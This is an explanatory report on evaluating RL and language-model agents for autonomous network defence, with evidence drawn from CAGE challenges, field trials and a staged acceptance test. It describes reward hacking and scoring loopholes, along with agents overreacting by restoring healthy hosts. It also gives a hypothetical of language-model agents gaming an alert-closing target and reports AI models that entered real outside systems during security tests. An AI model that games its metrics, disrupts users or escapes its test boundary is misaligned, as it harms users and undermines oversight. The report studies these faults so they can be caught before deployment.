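Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee published a paper on constraint-driven training for cyber defence in 2021. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) gave CAGE 4 agents three budgets for each 500-step episode: 50 restores, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 changes to traffic rules. Agents trained on reward alone averaged between 311 and 430 restores and exceeded the restore budget in every episode. One constrained agent averaged 15.5 restores and exceeded the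 budget in 0.3% of episodes, while a similar agent without constraints averaged 355.4 restores.

The effect is large, but Silva's conclusion that agents trained on reward alone lack operational discipline is too strong. Rice and colleagues counted about 77 restores an episode for KEEP and 37 for H-MARL in the same challenge, and neither had such a budget. A low violation rate also means little unless the agent still stops attacks, since an agent that never restored anything would have a rate of zero.

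The standard method limits only the average number of restores per episode, so an agent with a budget of 50 could use none in nine episodes and 500 in the tenth. Silva's constrained agent also checks its actions against the remaining budget and has a fallback for when the budget runs out, which makes the limit much firmer. But an attacker can use up that budget with false alerts, just as they can with the retail company's hourly cap. Silva's budget also counts every restore equally, so an owner would need a separate, smaller budget for servers.

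### Limiting the worst cases

An agent that causes $1,000 of outages every night has the same average as one that causes none on 99 nights and $100,000 on the hundredth. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of nights, the first agent averages $1,000 and the second $20,000. A designer can cap CVaR or give the worst episodes more weight in training.

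In their 2026 study, Bates and colleagues used CVaR only to measure agents after training, and called training with it a promising direction for cyber defence. Silva has since tried it. A more elaborate version of Silva's agent estimates CVaR and gives bad episodes more weight. It averaged 48.2 restores and broke the budget in 13.8% of episodes, so it was less restrained than the simpler constrained agent. It also differed in several other ways, such as having a model of the attacker's behaviour, so these figures don't isolate the effect of CVaR.

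The designer must also decide which losses the worst cases should include. Silva uses CVaR because of the rare episodes in which an attacker takes over a whole critical zone. An agent trained mainly to avoid such episodes may restore more hosts on weak evidence, much as Galinkin and colleagues' pessimistic defender did. To protect users, the designer would have to separately limit the worst outages that the agent itself causes.

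### Faster learning without new incentives

Designers often add small rewards for progress because agents learn slowly from rare outcomes. These rewards can backfire. If an agent earns a point each time it cleans a host, it can earn more points by letting an attacker back into the same host and cleaning it again.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state of the network a value, Φ, such as minus the number of compromised hosts. On each step the agent receives an extra reward of:

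γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The factor γ is the usual discount on later rewards. With γ at 1, the agent loses a point when a host is compromised and regains it when the host is clean again, so it gains nothing by letting the attacker back in. Bates and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that adding rewards of this form does not change the best policy.

That guarantee also means shaping can't fix a bad reward. If the original reward leaves out harm to users, the best policy will still ignore it, and the agent will only find that policy sooner. Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether a suitable Φ exists in cyber defence, where the agent sees only part of the network's state. The 2023 study's rescaled penalties and added bonuses were not this kind of shaping, so they didn't have the guarantee.

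### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can also write reward functions. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to revise the rewards in Cyberwheel, a training environment that they set up with 15 hosts. They gave the model the existing reward and asked how to make the defender more proactive. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

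The existing reward subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy and nothing for waiting. The model's first version added 20 points for placing a decoy and subtracted 5 for waiting. After further prompting, its second version subtracted 5 for either action. The researchers also had the model draft "aggressive" and "stealthy" sets of values for the attacker's actions, which affect the defender's reward.

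They measured how many steps passed before the attacker first did serious damage, and reported the number of steps exceeded in 95% of episodes. With the original attacker values, the existing reward did best, at 15 steps compared with 11 for both versions of the model. With the stealthy values, the second version reached 18 steps, while the first version and the existing reward both reached 13. With the aggressive values, the second version reached 15, the first 12 and the existing reward 10.

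The attacker followed the same script throughout, and only the numbers in the defender's reward changed, although Mukherjee and colleagues present these as results against different kinds of attacker. Each result comes from 50 episodes, so two or three episodes determine the 95% figure. The experiment shows that a model can write a reward that works, and that how well that reward works depends heavily on what else is in the formula.

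The experiment doesn't test whether a model can account for the harm of defending, because decoys don't interrupt anyone. The first version of the reward would be dangerous if applied to disruptive actions, since an agent that earned 20 points for every isolation and lost 5 for waiting would keep isolating healthy hosts. The prompt asked for a proactive defender and didn't mention users. An owner who has a model draft a reward should tell it who uses each system, then calculate how many minutes of attacker control the draft treats as equal to one minute of outage on each important server.

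## How trained agents overreact and exploit their scoring

If a trained agent restores 50 healthy workstations in one night, its owner can't tell from that number alone what went wrong. The reward formula may have raised the agent's score for needless restores, so the agent learned to make them. Or the agent may have lost points for them in training but kept making them because it couldn't tell healthy hosts from compromised ones. A bug in the simulator may also have made restoring look more useful than it is on a real network.

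It's tempting to call all of this reward hacking, but the repairs are different:

| Fault | What the agent does | Effect on its training score | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Scores well without achieving what the designers wanted | Raises it | The reward |
| Overreaction | Responds more harshly than the attack requires | Lowers it, if the reward counts disruption | The training, the alerts or the agent's permissions |
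| Exploiting the simulator | Relies on something that a real network wouldn't do | Raises it until someone fixes the simulator | The simulator |

An agent isn't gaming its reward when it would have scored higher without the behaviour. By this test, most of the documented faults in trained network defenders are overreaction.

### Who won CAGE 2, and how

Much of the evidence comes from entries to the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* gives results for 17 of the 18 entries to CAGE 2. Each entry defended the network in runs of 30, 50 and 100 turns against three attackers: B-line, which attacked directly, Meander, which explored the network, and one that did nothing. The organisers ran every combination of attacker and run length 1,000 times. An entry's final score was the sum of its results, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022).

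The table shows the top three entries and the last. The losses are midpoints of the published ranges, and the totals are calculated assuming no loss against the idle attacker.

| Place | Method | Loss to B-line, 100 turns | Loss to Meander, 100 turns | Total loss, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hierarchical PPO with hand-written rules | 13.8 | 16.6 | 54.6 |
| 2 | Ensemble of PPO ensembles | 11.4 | 19.4 | 56.9 |
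| 3 | Hierarchical PPO | 12.8 | 17.7 | 57.1 |
| 17 | Ensemble using another algorithm | 24.0 | 67.9 | 145.7 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common RL algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. A hierarchical entry first identifies which attacker it faces, then switches to a policy trained against that attacker. An ensemble runs several policies and takes the action most of them choose.

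These scores are a poor measure of service to users, because CAGE 2 simulates no users. Almost all entries lost no points against the idle attacker, which means they never restored a host. That is a good sign, but with no users active on the network, there was little to set off a false alert. An entry could also have ended processes on healthy hosts for the whole episode and still scored a perfect zero, because the scoring does not penalize that action.

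The reward does discourage the crudest overreaction. The organisers supplied a simple defender that only restored hosts, and *Beyond CAGE* reports that a basic PPO agent clearly beat it on every measure.

### Restores where a removal would have worked

Claypoole and colleagues (2025) examined individual actions instead of total scores. They found that, over 9,000 episodes, 65 to 70% of restores by two of the top CAGE 2 agents hit hosts where the milder remove action would have worked. In CAGE 2, remove works until the attacker gains administrator rights on the host.

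This is overreaction rather than reward hacking, because the agents lost a point for each restore and would have lost none for a removal. Restoring is partly justified because the agents can't be certain what rights the attacker has. But if removal fails about a third of the time, trying it first is still better unless a failure loses more than about 3 points, including the point for the restore that must follow.

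A failed removal on a workstation loses the defender 1.1 points, 0.1 for one more turn of attacker control and 1 for the restore. On a server it loses 2 points, or 3 if the defender needs an extra turn to notice the failure. The loss exceeds 10 points if the attacker is about to disrupt the operational server. Going straight to a restore was therefore a clear mistake on most workstations, a close call on some servers and sensible in an emergency. This calculation applies one average failure rate to every host, and an agent with good alerts could do better.

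In an office, the same habit would leave clerks without their workstations for hours and destroy any files saved only there. Of every 100 clerks affected, 65 to 70 could have lost only an open program window.

One of the two agents also spent 56% of its actions on removals that almost never did anything. The reward neither penalized nor rewarded these useless removals, so they too were overreaction rather than exploitation of the scoring. On a real network, a removal on a healthy host might close a program that somebody was using.

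The contest's organisers had described the winner's strategy of analysing hosts and removing the attacker as highly effective, provided the agent picked the right host. They compared strategies by what share of an agent's actions was of each type. Those shares are the same whether an agent's removals end an intrusion or do nothing, so Claypoole and colleagues' count is better evidence.

### CAGE 4 and its simulated users

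Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, present CAGE 4 as a test of whether teams of RL agents can defend a larger network than a single agent can. Because it has simulated users, its scores say more about service. Rice and colleagues give these averages for 500-step episodes:

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
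| First place | −113.81 |
| Second place | −118.46 |
| H-MARL Expert, released after the contest | −129.53 |
| KEEP, fifth of 14 | −193.68 |
| No defence | −6,592.68 |

KEEP represents the network as a graph and trains with PPO, while H-MARL Expert has a top-level policy that chooses among specialist ones.

Doing nothing would have earned about third place in the Cyber Grand Challenge. In CAGE 4 it scores very badly, and even fifth-placed KEEP avoids 97% of the loss from doing nothing. Much of that loss comes from users being unable to work, so these defenders serve users better than no defender would. But the total doesn't separate the outages the attacker caused from those the defender caused.

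The ranking at the top isn't reliable. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, which alone gives its 100-episode average a standard error of about 6 points. If the leading entries vary as much, their scores don't show which of the top two is better. When Rice and colleagues removed the randomness by making KEEP always take its highest-rated action, its average loss rose from 187 points to 552. An owner who wanted a more predictable agent might make the same change without expecting it to hurt performance.

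### How often KEEP restored healthy hosts

Rice and colleagues compared KEEP's actions with the true state of the network. KEEP completed 77.1 restores an episode, and an attacker was present just before completion in 45.6% of them, so it rebuilt about 42 clean hosts an episode. Each restore takes five steps, so those hosts were out of use for a total of about 210 steps. The agents defend roughly 70 hosts on average, so this is about 0.6% of the hosts' total time. The harm depends heavily on which hosts were restored, since losing the payroll machine for an hour matters more than losing a spare.

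Restoring a host that turns out to be clean can still be the right decision. Under the act-or-wait rule, a 46% chance of compromise justifies a restore if the attack would do more than about twice as much harm as the restore. KEEP's removals are harder to justify. Only 24.1% of them hit a compromised host, and attackers held 18.9% of the defended hosts at any given time, so KEEP did little better than random selection would have.

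Old alerts may explain many of the mistakes. About 72% of KEEP's restores hit a host that had produced an alert since its last restore or removal, although Rice and colleagues warn that their reconstruction may overstate this figure. Such alerts are weak evidence of an attacker. In related runs, an attacker was present only 28.5% of the time on hosts with an outstanding alert, because users cause false alerts and alerts stay on record after the attacker has gone.

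H-MARL Expert's developers report that 73% of its restores and removals addressed real compromises, compared with 33% for KEEP by a similar measure. It also restored hosts half as often as KEEP and lost fewer points, so good defence in CAGE 4 doesn't require constant restores.

More accurate restores don't always raise the score. Rice and colleagues added a supervising rule with access to the true state of the network. It ordered restores only on compromised hosts, and KEEP acted the rest of the time. The share of accurate restores rose to 65.2%, but the average score fell by 5.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined defender made more restores, which added 36.9 points in penalties and saved only 31.4 elsewhere. A company choosing between the two defenders on score alone would have no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

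### Responses that were too mild

Trained agents can also err in the other direction. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues trained teams of agents on CAGE 4 with several RL methods, five times each. PPO-based teams did best but scored below the contest's leaders. Letting the agents exchange messages produced no lasting improvement, and rewarding each agent for the state of its own part of the network led to worse results than a shared reward.

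Rigoni and colleagues then looked at which action the agents chose most often at each stage of an attack. The agents mostly analysed hosts or placed decoys early on and took stronger action once the attacker had broken in, which is roughly what a good analyst does. But they often kept analysing even when the attacker had full control of a host. The researchers found no consistent link between what the attacker did and how the agents reacted. They concluded that the policies fell short of good security practice and were not ready for real networks.

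Their method leaves some doubt about the cause. They excluded the "do nothing" action to make the patterns easier to read, so the results don't show how often the agents simply waited. The agents also couldn't see that the attacker had full control, and a human analyst with the same poor alerts might investigate further too. Still, a defender that investigates a fully compromised server instead of acting is no safer for its users than one that rebuilds healthy hosts. Raising the penalty for every restore to curb overreaction may produce this kind of defender.

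### Bugs that agents can learn from

*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) documents three kinds of bug in the CAGE 2 simulator. Some actions didn't work as intended. For example, the simulator mistook one type of decoy for another, and nothing could remove a decoy called Femitter once it was on a host. The penalty for an exploited host applied reliably only after certain kinds of exploit. On some hosts, the defender was much less likely to receive an alert when the attacker broke in. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced the defenders' strategies.

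The contest results contain a possible example. The first- and fifth-placed entries both favoured the Femitter decoy, and the second-placed entry used it heavily against B-line. A decoy that stays in place permanently gives lasting benefit for a single action. But the agents may have favoured Femitter for a legitimate reason, since Emerson and colleagues' tables appear to show that the attacker prefers the kind of service it imitates. Retraining those entries in the corrected simulator and checking whether they still favoured Femitter would help settle the question.

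Emerson and colleagues also built MiniCAGE, a faster rewrite of the simulator. Three simple scripted defenders got nearly the same scores in it as in the original. This match is reassuring for simple defenders, but a trained agent plays thousands of episodes and has far more chances to come across a bug.

An agent can also come to depend on simulator behaviour that is intended but unrealistic. In CAGE 2, the defender needs one turn to place a decoy, and the attacker usually needs at least two to detect that it is fake. The B-line attacker then continues with the same plan, so a defender can stall it by repeating a few good decoys. A human intruder who hit the same fake service several times would probably try something else.

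The attacker in CAGE 4 also follows regular patterns. Rice and colleagues altered it to gain full control of hosts faster and to keep returning to those it already held. Average losses rose about sixfold, to 1,116 points for KEEP and 843 for H-MARL. Part of this increase comes from the greater damage the altered attacker does with each host it takes, so the increase doesn't measure how closely the agents had fitted themselves to the usual attacker.

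Some bugs lower an agent's score and make it look worse than it is. CAGE 4, for example, penalizes agents for restore orders that the simulator discards. H-MARL normally avoids this penalty by checking whether an agent is busy. With the check off, it sent 146 more restore orders per episode, and the simulator discarded all of them. Its completed actions were identical at every step to those with the check on. Anyone who counted orders would have seen 183 restores instead of 37 and wrongly diagnosed a severe overreaction.

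Ordinary use of a network can also lower a defender's score, as users' traffic alone did in the third CAGE challenge, which took place on a network of drones. To learn how many points a defender lost there through its own decisions, a researcher would first have to measure how much the same traffic lowers the score when there is no attack.

### Few clear cases of reward hacking

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* lets the organisers remove any entry that gains an unfair advantage by "exploiting any mechanism". This rule is a precaution, not evidence that anyone did so.

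Some loopholes are easy to find by reading the scoring rules. CAGE 4, for example, has no penalty for cutting users off from services in Operational Zone A during that zone's mission. An agent that cut them off to stop the attacker from spreading would raise its score while users lost the services they needed most. That would be reward hacking, but the loophole's existence doesn't show that any agent has used it.

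Among the experiments described earlier, the closest example of agents exploiting their scoring comes from Bates and colleagues, whose sparse rewards led some agents to restore a node at every step. Those rewards did not penalize restoring. But restoring a clean node earned no points in itself, and the agents couldn't be sure which nodes were clean, so the behavior is better described as overreaction that the reward permitted. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, teams did game the performance score by stripping padding out of the services, but the human builders found that trick.

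The evidence is thin partly because reward hacking is difficult to prove. A researcher needs a measure of what the designers wanted that is separate from the reward, and contest results usually include only the reward. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4's evaluation script saves neither the true state of the network nor the reward at each step. None of the four entries that finished above KEEP released its code, so outsiders can't check whether those scores came from good defence or from a loophole.

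Published scores can be hard to interpret even when researchers also report the agent's actions. HC-MARL, a defender from 2026, has a reported average loss of 146.2 points. In separate runs it made about 230 restores an episode, which would lose it about 230 points in restore penalties alone. Rice and colleagues suggest that either the reported score leaves out those penalties or the scored runs contained far fewer restores, but an owner couldn't tell which from the score.

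### Language models as defenders in CAGE 4

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of CAGE 4's defending agents. They compared a team of five GPT-4o-mini agents with five RL agents running a version of KEEP that the researchers had retrained. Each team played two episodes against each of several scripted attackers. The RL team averaged −493 points and the language-model team averaged −2,547.

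When the attacker concentrated on disrupting important services, the language-model team scored lower than a network with no defenders. Castro and colleagues partly blame the reward, which measures lost availability and so doesn't penalize an intruder for gaining high privileges on a few hosts without interrupting anyone. That may explain why the undefended network scored as well as it did, but not why adding defenders made the score worse, because the same reward applied to both. The defenders may have interrupted users themselves or changed the course of the attack. The result may also be bad luck, since it comes from two episodes.

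Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation because the models weren't trained on CAGE 4's reward. The prompt told each model that it was a security expert defending a network, and didn't mention a reward or a game.

The set-up probably lowered the scores in other ways. In earlier trials with one GPT-4o-mini agent alongside standard defenders, the score was −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with the expert-role prompt. Castro and colleagues still chose the role prompt because it had done better with another model. They left "do nothing" off the list of actions to keep the agents active. In one episode, about a fifth of a model's explanations were about a decoy it was still deploying, yet it ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders.

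In the episode that Castro and colleagues examined in detail, a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, worked alongside four RL agents. The model mostly placed decoys and analysed hosts, and avoided restoring them. The researchers suspect that their own prompt caused this, because it described how restoring a host or blocking traffic could interrupt users. An owner can apparently make a model more cautious by adding a sentence or two to its prompt, without retraining it, but this caution may disappear when someone rewrites the prompt.

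When the prompt didn't define "remove", the model treated it as disconnecting the host, but it meant deleting malicious processes. On a live network, a model making that mistake could act as if it had cut off an attacker who was still connected. The model also sometimes mixed up which agent had sent a warning.

Castro and colleagues described the RL agent, KEEP, as passive, sleeping for long periods and using restores only as a last resort. The sleep may be misleading, because KEEP has no sleep action and the simulator records sleep whenever an agent is still busy with an earlier task. The released version of KEEP also completes 77 restores an episode, which hardly seems like a last resort, although the retrained version may have behaved differently.

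All of these language models are now old. Even o3-mini, which scored highest of the models that Castro and colleagues tried alongside RL agents, is far behind current ones. The −2,547 is therefore a poor guide to what a language-model defender could do today. Models that can take over a hardened network unaided are clearly far more capable with networks than GPT-4o-mini was, but attack tests don't measure whether they would leave a busy server running when the evidence of compromise is weak.

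Even without a numerical reward, a language-model agent could game whatever target its owner sets. Suppose the retail company tells a team of agents to clear the alert queue by morning. One agent could mark every alert as harmless without investigating, which leaves any attacker in place. Another could isolate every flagged host, which closes the alerts but disconnects the staff. Both shortcuts would score well if the company judged the agents by how many alerts they close.

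## Testing an agent before it acts on a live network

Researchers found nearly all the trained agents' faults in simulators, where a needless restore lowers the agent's score but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. An owner needs to find such faults before the agent can act on a real payment server. Testing in stages, each closer to the live network, lets the owner catch many of them with little disruption.

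| Stage | What runs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A program that imitates hosts, users and attackers | Behaviour over thousands of episodes, including rare ones | Whether real alerts and commands work as the program assumes |
| Emulation | Real operating systems and security software on virtual machines | Whether the agent can read real alerts and carry out its actions | How it behaves on the owner's own network |
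| Replica | A copy of the owner's main systems and settings | Which services fail when the agent isolates a host | What real staff and intruders will do |
| Shadow running | The agent reads live alerts and records what it would do, while analysts make the decisions | How often it would act on real false alerts | The effects of its actions |
| Limited trial | The agent takes a few reversible actions on a few low-value hosts | Whether commands and reversals work, and how users react | Rare errors, and errors on servers |

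If the owner retrains the agent after a failure, the new version should start again at the first stage, since retraining can introduce new faults.

### Two gaps between a simulator and a real network

Hicks and colleagues distinguish the virtualisation gap, which is the difference between the simulated hosts, users and attackers and the real ones, from the modelling gap. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into a reinforcement learning problem, which means deciding what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how time passes and what earns a reward. A perfect copy of a company's network would still have a modelling gap if the agent received only one bit of information per host while an analyst could read the logs.

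They recommend basing simulated users' activity on real logs where possible, with enough harmless oddities to make detection harder. Realistic users can also reverse a defender's actions. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on a network of virtual machines, the simulated staff switched computers back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers removed that ability, although real staff might well do the same.

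The attackers used in testing also need to vary. Frazer-Nash reports that the winner of CAGE 2 was highly exploitable once the attacker changed strategy. Miles's *AI vs. AI* describes a training method that addresses this weakness. It measures exploitability, or how much an attacker gains by switching to the tactics that the defender handles worst. Training a CAGE 2 defender against a growing set of opponents cut its exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50. A negative value means that the search found no better tactics for the attacker, but a stronger search might.

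Hicks and colleagues also warn against "magic" observations, facts that a simulator gives the agent but no monitoring tool could supply, such as whether an attacker controls a host. TERLA, the agent with a short list of coarse actions, avoids them because it chooses its targets using kinds of alert that real intrusion detectors also produce.

In CAGE 4, separate TERLA agents for each part of the network acted on 6 to 7% of steps and standard PPO agents on about a third, yet their scores were about the same, at −2,773 and −2,825. A single TERLA agent, copied into every part of the network without retraining, scored −2,048. The contest's leaders scored better than −120, though *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* points out that their builders designed them specifically to win.

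Acting less often is a good sign, but the study doesn't report how many of TERLA's restores were on clean hosts. TERLA takes the right kind of input, but the alerts came from the simulator, and nobody has shown that it can handle the volume and messiness of a real detector's output.

Many simulators also misrepresent time by giving every action one turn, while real actions take seconds or minutes and can overlap. Suppose isolating a host takes one turn in training but four minutes on the live network because the command waits in a queue. An agent that sees no change might conclude that isolation has failed and shut the host down. Hicks and colleagues recommend varying how long actions take and how soon their effects appear. For simulators that have to keep turns, they advise checking how much the results depend on the order of turns.

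Average reward measures only how well the agent has learned to maximise the reward. Hicks and colleagues therefore want evaluators to use the simulator's true state, as the ground-truth score does, to record which hosts attackers reached and where the agent acted. They also call for several independent training runs, since a single agent may perform well by chance.

### From a simulator to real software

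Few researchers have gone on to test their agents on an emulated network. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) calls a proper evaluation of this kind "a major work in itself, without much precedent". Nyberg and colleagues have since done one, training agents in that simulator and testing them on 37 virtual machines with real monitoring software, simulated staff and an automated attacker. The comparable experiments they found had all used fewer than ten hosts.

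The defender could shut a host down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. In each two-hour run it built up costs for every host the attacker controlled and every host the defender had disabled. One attacker explored widely, and the other took the fastest path to the payroll server. With staff active, the average costs were:

| Defender | Exploring attacker: cost of defending | Exploring attacker: total cost | Direct attacker: cost of defending | Direct attacker: total cost |
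|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Acts on every alert | 10,107 | 12,157 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| RL, trained without alert errors | 12,456 | 14,270 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| RL, trained with alert errors | 5,565 | 8,597 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Human | 1,069 | 2,875 | 815 | 2,956 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing beat every agent. If the agents' behavior didn't change, that attacker would have to do about 3.4 times as much harm before the best agent was worth running. People did far better than the agents, mainly because they ignored false alerts, but only five took part.

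Training in the simulator with 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts cut the cost of defending by more than half against both attackers. The real software was noisier. With no attacker present, each type of attack signal had a 1.7% chance of a false alert at every 30-second step, and staff activity raised that to 3.3%.

The harm totals depend on how the network's designers rated its hosts. They gave an ordinary workstation the same availability rating as the payroll server, so the totals may exaggerate the harm of disabling workstations. An owner who repeated the test with different ratings could get a different ranking of the defenders.

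Several mishaps would have been hard to find in a simulator:

- The first version of the blocking action also stopped the host's alerts from reaching the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there.
- Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the agent assumed that they had succeeded.
- The attacker's software broke for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed only when they compared the results with a defender that did nothing.

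After that, the researchers began each day by running the attacker with no defender. Any owner can copy this check with little effort. But the full test's 134 runs, including half an hour each for the network to settle, add up to about 14 days of running time.

### What transferred in Britain's trials

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded until March 2025, moved several agents out of simulators. Frazer-Nash reports that the programme transferred agents to an emulator, a stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system, and a drone, where early field trials showed that the agent's responses worked with the aircraft's systems.

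One team built a simulator and an emulator together so that both offered the same actions, based on real security tools. Miles reports that training in the simulator was more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system, and that the team then transferred agents to the emulator. The team used a language model to generate 80 practice networks, averaging 24 computers each. Defensive agents trained on more of these networks did better on networks they hadn't seen.

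Moving agents onto equipment took much more work. The ship project ran for 13 months, and Dstl had to write a layer of software between the agents and the control system. Security rules meant much of the work took place on site. The programme spent over £20 million on more than 100 research tasks, but Frazer-Nash doesn't say how much of that was spent on moving agents onto equipment.

Other companies in the programme trained a further set of agents in a simulator. QinetiQ, a defence company, acted as the independent evaluator. It tested the agents in that simulator and then tested the best one on a more realistic virtual network. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a useful test design. The evaluators measured whether different kinds of users could still complete their missions, and compared the network under four conditions:

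- no attack and no agent
- an attack and no agent
- an attack with the agent defending
- the agent running with no attack

The fourth condition isolates the harm the agent causes by itself. The evaluators found mismatches between the two environments' settings and concluded that more varied training would make the agents more robust.

Neither company reports how many healthy systems the agents interrupted. The trials are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can operate real equipment, but not that they can do so without causing needless outages. QinetiQ says the armed forces still need acceptance frameworks, meaning agreed standards for when an agent is good enough to use. Dstl's next step was a cautious one, which Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) describes as a two-year project on situational awareness for human users or future teams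 of people and AI.

An agent that succeeds on one network may not succeed on another. *ARENA* (2026) proposes to measure this by keeping the attacker the same and changing the network. On an unfamiliar network, an agent may recognise an attack but lack the information it needs to respond safely, such as which service a host supports. A supplier's results from its own demonstration network are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a customer's network.

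### Keeping the test network separate

A realistic replica needs realistic attackers, and the most capable automated attackers are now AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

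Telling a model that everything is simulated does not contain it, and may make it more reckless if the claim is wrong. A firewall that the model can't change should block all traffic leaving the test network. Before each run, someone should try to reach the internet and the company's live systems from inside the test network.

The defending agent also needs to be kept separate from the live network. A replica copies real settings, which may include the address and password of the server that isolates machines. If the agent in the replica sends its command to the live server, it could disconnect the real order database. The replica should have its own management server, and its passwords should not work anywhere else.

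### An acceptance test for 20,000 hosts

Suppose the retail company builds a replica with its essential servers and a sample of its workstations, and bases the simulated staff on its own logs. It tests two agents on 200 nights with an attack and 200 without one, each followed by a working day. It also runs the same nights with a defender that takes no action.

The main measure is user-hours lost, the number of people who can't work multiplied by how long they wait. If the help desk reconnects a wrongly isolated workstation two hours after its user arrives, the company loses 2 user-hours. If 150 people had to wait two hours for an ordinary server, the company would lose 300.

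The company sets its limits before it sees any results. All the figures here are invented and scaled up to the full network:

| | Limit | Idle | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack nights** | | | | |
| User-hours lost, average | 450 | 900 | 240 | 310 |
| User-hours lost, average of worst 5% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3,800 | 1,100 |
| Clean hosts isolated, average | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Quiet nights** | | | | |
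| Workstations isolated, total | 400 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Servers isolated, total | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| User-hours lost, average | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

Agent A has the better average on attack nights but fails the test. Its worst 5% of attack nights (10 of 200) are nearly twice as bad as the limit allows. On quiet nights, servers make up 2% of the hosts it isolates but account for three quarters of the user-hours lost.

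The right choice also depends on how often attacks happen. Agent A saves 660 user-hours on an average attack night and loses 12 on a quiet one, so it is better than doing nothing only if attacks come more often than about one night in 56. Agent B is better than doing nothing if they come more often than one night in 296. Agent A does better than agent B on average only if attacks come more often than one night in eight.

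User-hours don't measure stolen data, so the company needs a separate limit on how many customer records the attacker reaches. It should also test how the agent handles failures, for example by feeding it the faulty rule that flags 3,000 healthy laptops or by silently dropping some of its commands.

### How many quiet nights are enough

Agent B isolated no servers in 200 quiet nights, but its true error rate may not be zero. Suppose it wrongly isolates servers at an average rate of *r* per night, and that the errors are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* nights is then e^(−*rn*). To support a claimed rate with 95% confidence, the company needs enough nights that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. That requires:

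*n* ≥ 3/*r*

On this test, 200 clean nights support a claim of no more than one wrongly isolated server every 67 nights, or between five and six a year. Supporting a lower rate takes longer, and any error during the test raises the number of nights needed:

| Claimed rate of wrong isolations | Quiet nights needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 nights | 30 | 48 | 63 |
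| One in 30 nights | 90 | 143 | 189 |
| One in 100 nights | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| One a year | 1,094 | 1,732 | 2,298 |

Three years of error-free testing is impractical on a live network, especially because the count restarts whenever the agent is retrained. Ten replicas could run 1,094 nights in under four months, but the nights only count as separate tests if they differ. Nyberg and colleagues' agents always respond to the same input with the same action, so replaying a recorded night to such an agent adds no evidence.

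False alarms cluster, so testing the agent on a thousand ordinary nights also shows little about how it will behave on the night after a faulty rule update, or at the end of the month when the accounts department runs unusual jobs. The company should include such nights in the test and report their results separately. If it can't gather enough evidence that the agent can safely isolate servers, it can let the agent isolate only workstations and leave servers to people.

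### Shadow running and a limited trial

In shadow running, the agent receives the company's real alerts for the first time. TERLA's developers recommend a similar step, in which the agent advises people on an emulated network with a real detector. On the live network, analysts should record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, because its suggestion could sway them.

When the agent and an analyst disagree, the agent may be right, because the analyst may have missed an intruder. Someone therefore has to examine a sample of the hosts that the agent would have isolated and a sample of those it would have left alone. The company also can't be certain that the live network is free of attacks on any given night. To check that the agent detects real attacks, the company can hire testers to break into a few agreed hosts.

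The agent's actions in shadow running also don't affect what happens next. If it orders a laptop isolated, the laptop keeps producing alerts, and the agent may repeat the order forty times. The company should count those orders as one isolation. Shadow running also can't show whether a real isolation would have stopped the attack or broken a service that nobody knew about.

In the limited trial, the company lets agent B isolate any of 200 ordinary workstations. Each isolation ends after 15 minutes unless it is confirmed. In the replica, agent B wrongly isolated one of 18,400 workstations a night. At that rate, the company should expect one error among the 200 every 92 nights. A month without complaints would be weak evidence about the error rate, and even 276 nights without an error would only just support the rate measured in the replica.

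A short trial is better suited to testing the systems and procedures around the agent. The company can order some isolations itself, after warning the users, and check that each command reaches the right laptop, that the laptop reconnects on time and that its user knows whom to call. It can then extend the trial to more workstations in steps. Servers need a separate trial because errors on workstations reveal little about which services would fail when the agent isolates a server. That trial should start with a server that has a working spare.

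## Writing rules of engagement

An agent that has passed its trials still needs written orders for regular service. Armed forces call such orders rules of engagement, and use them to set when troops may start or continue fighting. For a defensive agent, they specify which actions it may take, where, when and on whose authority.

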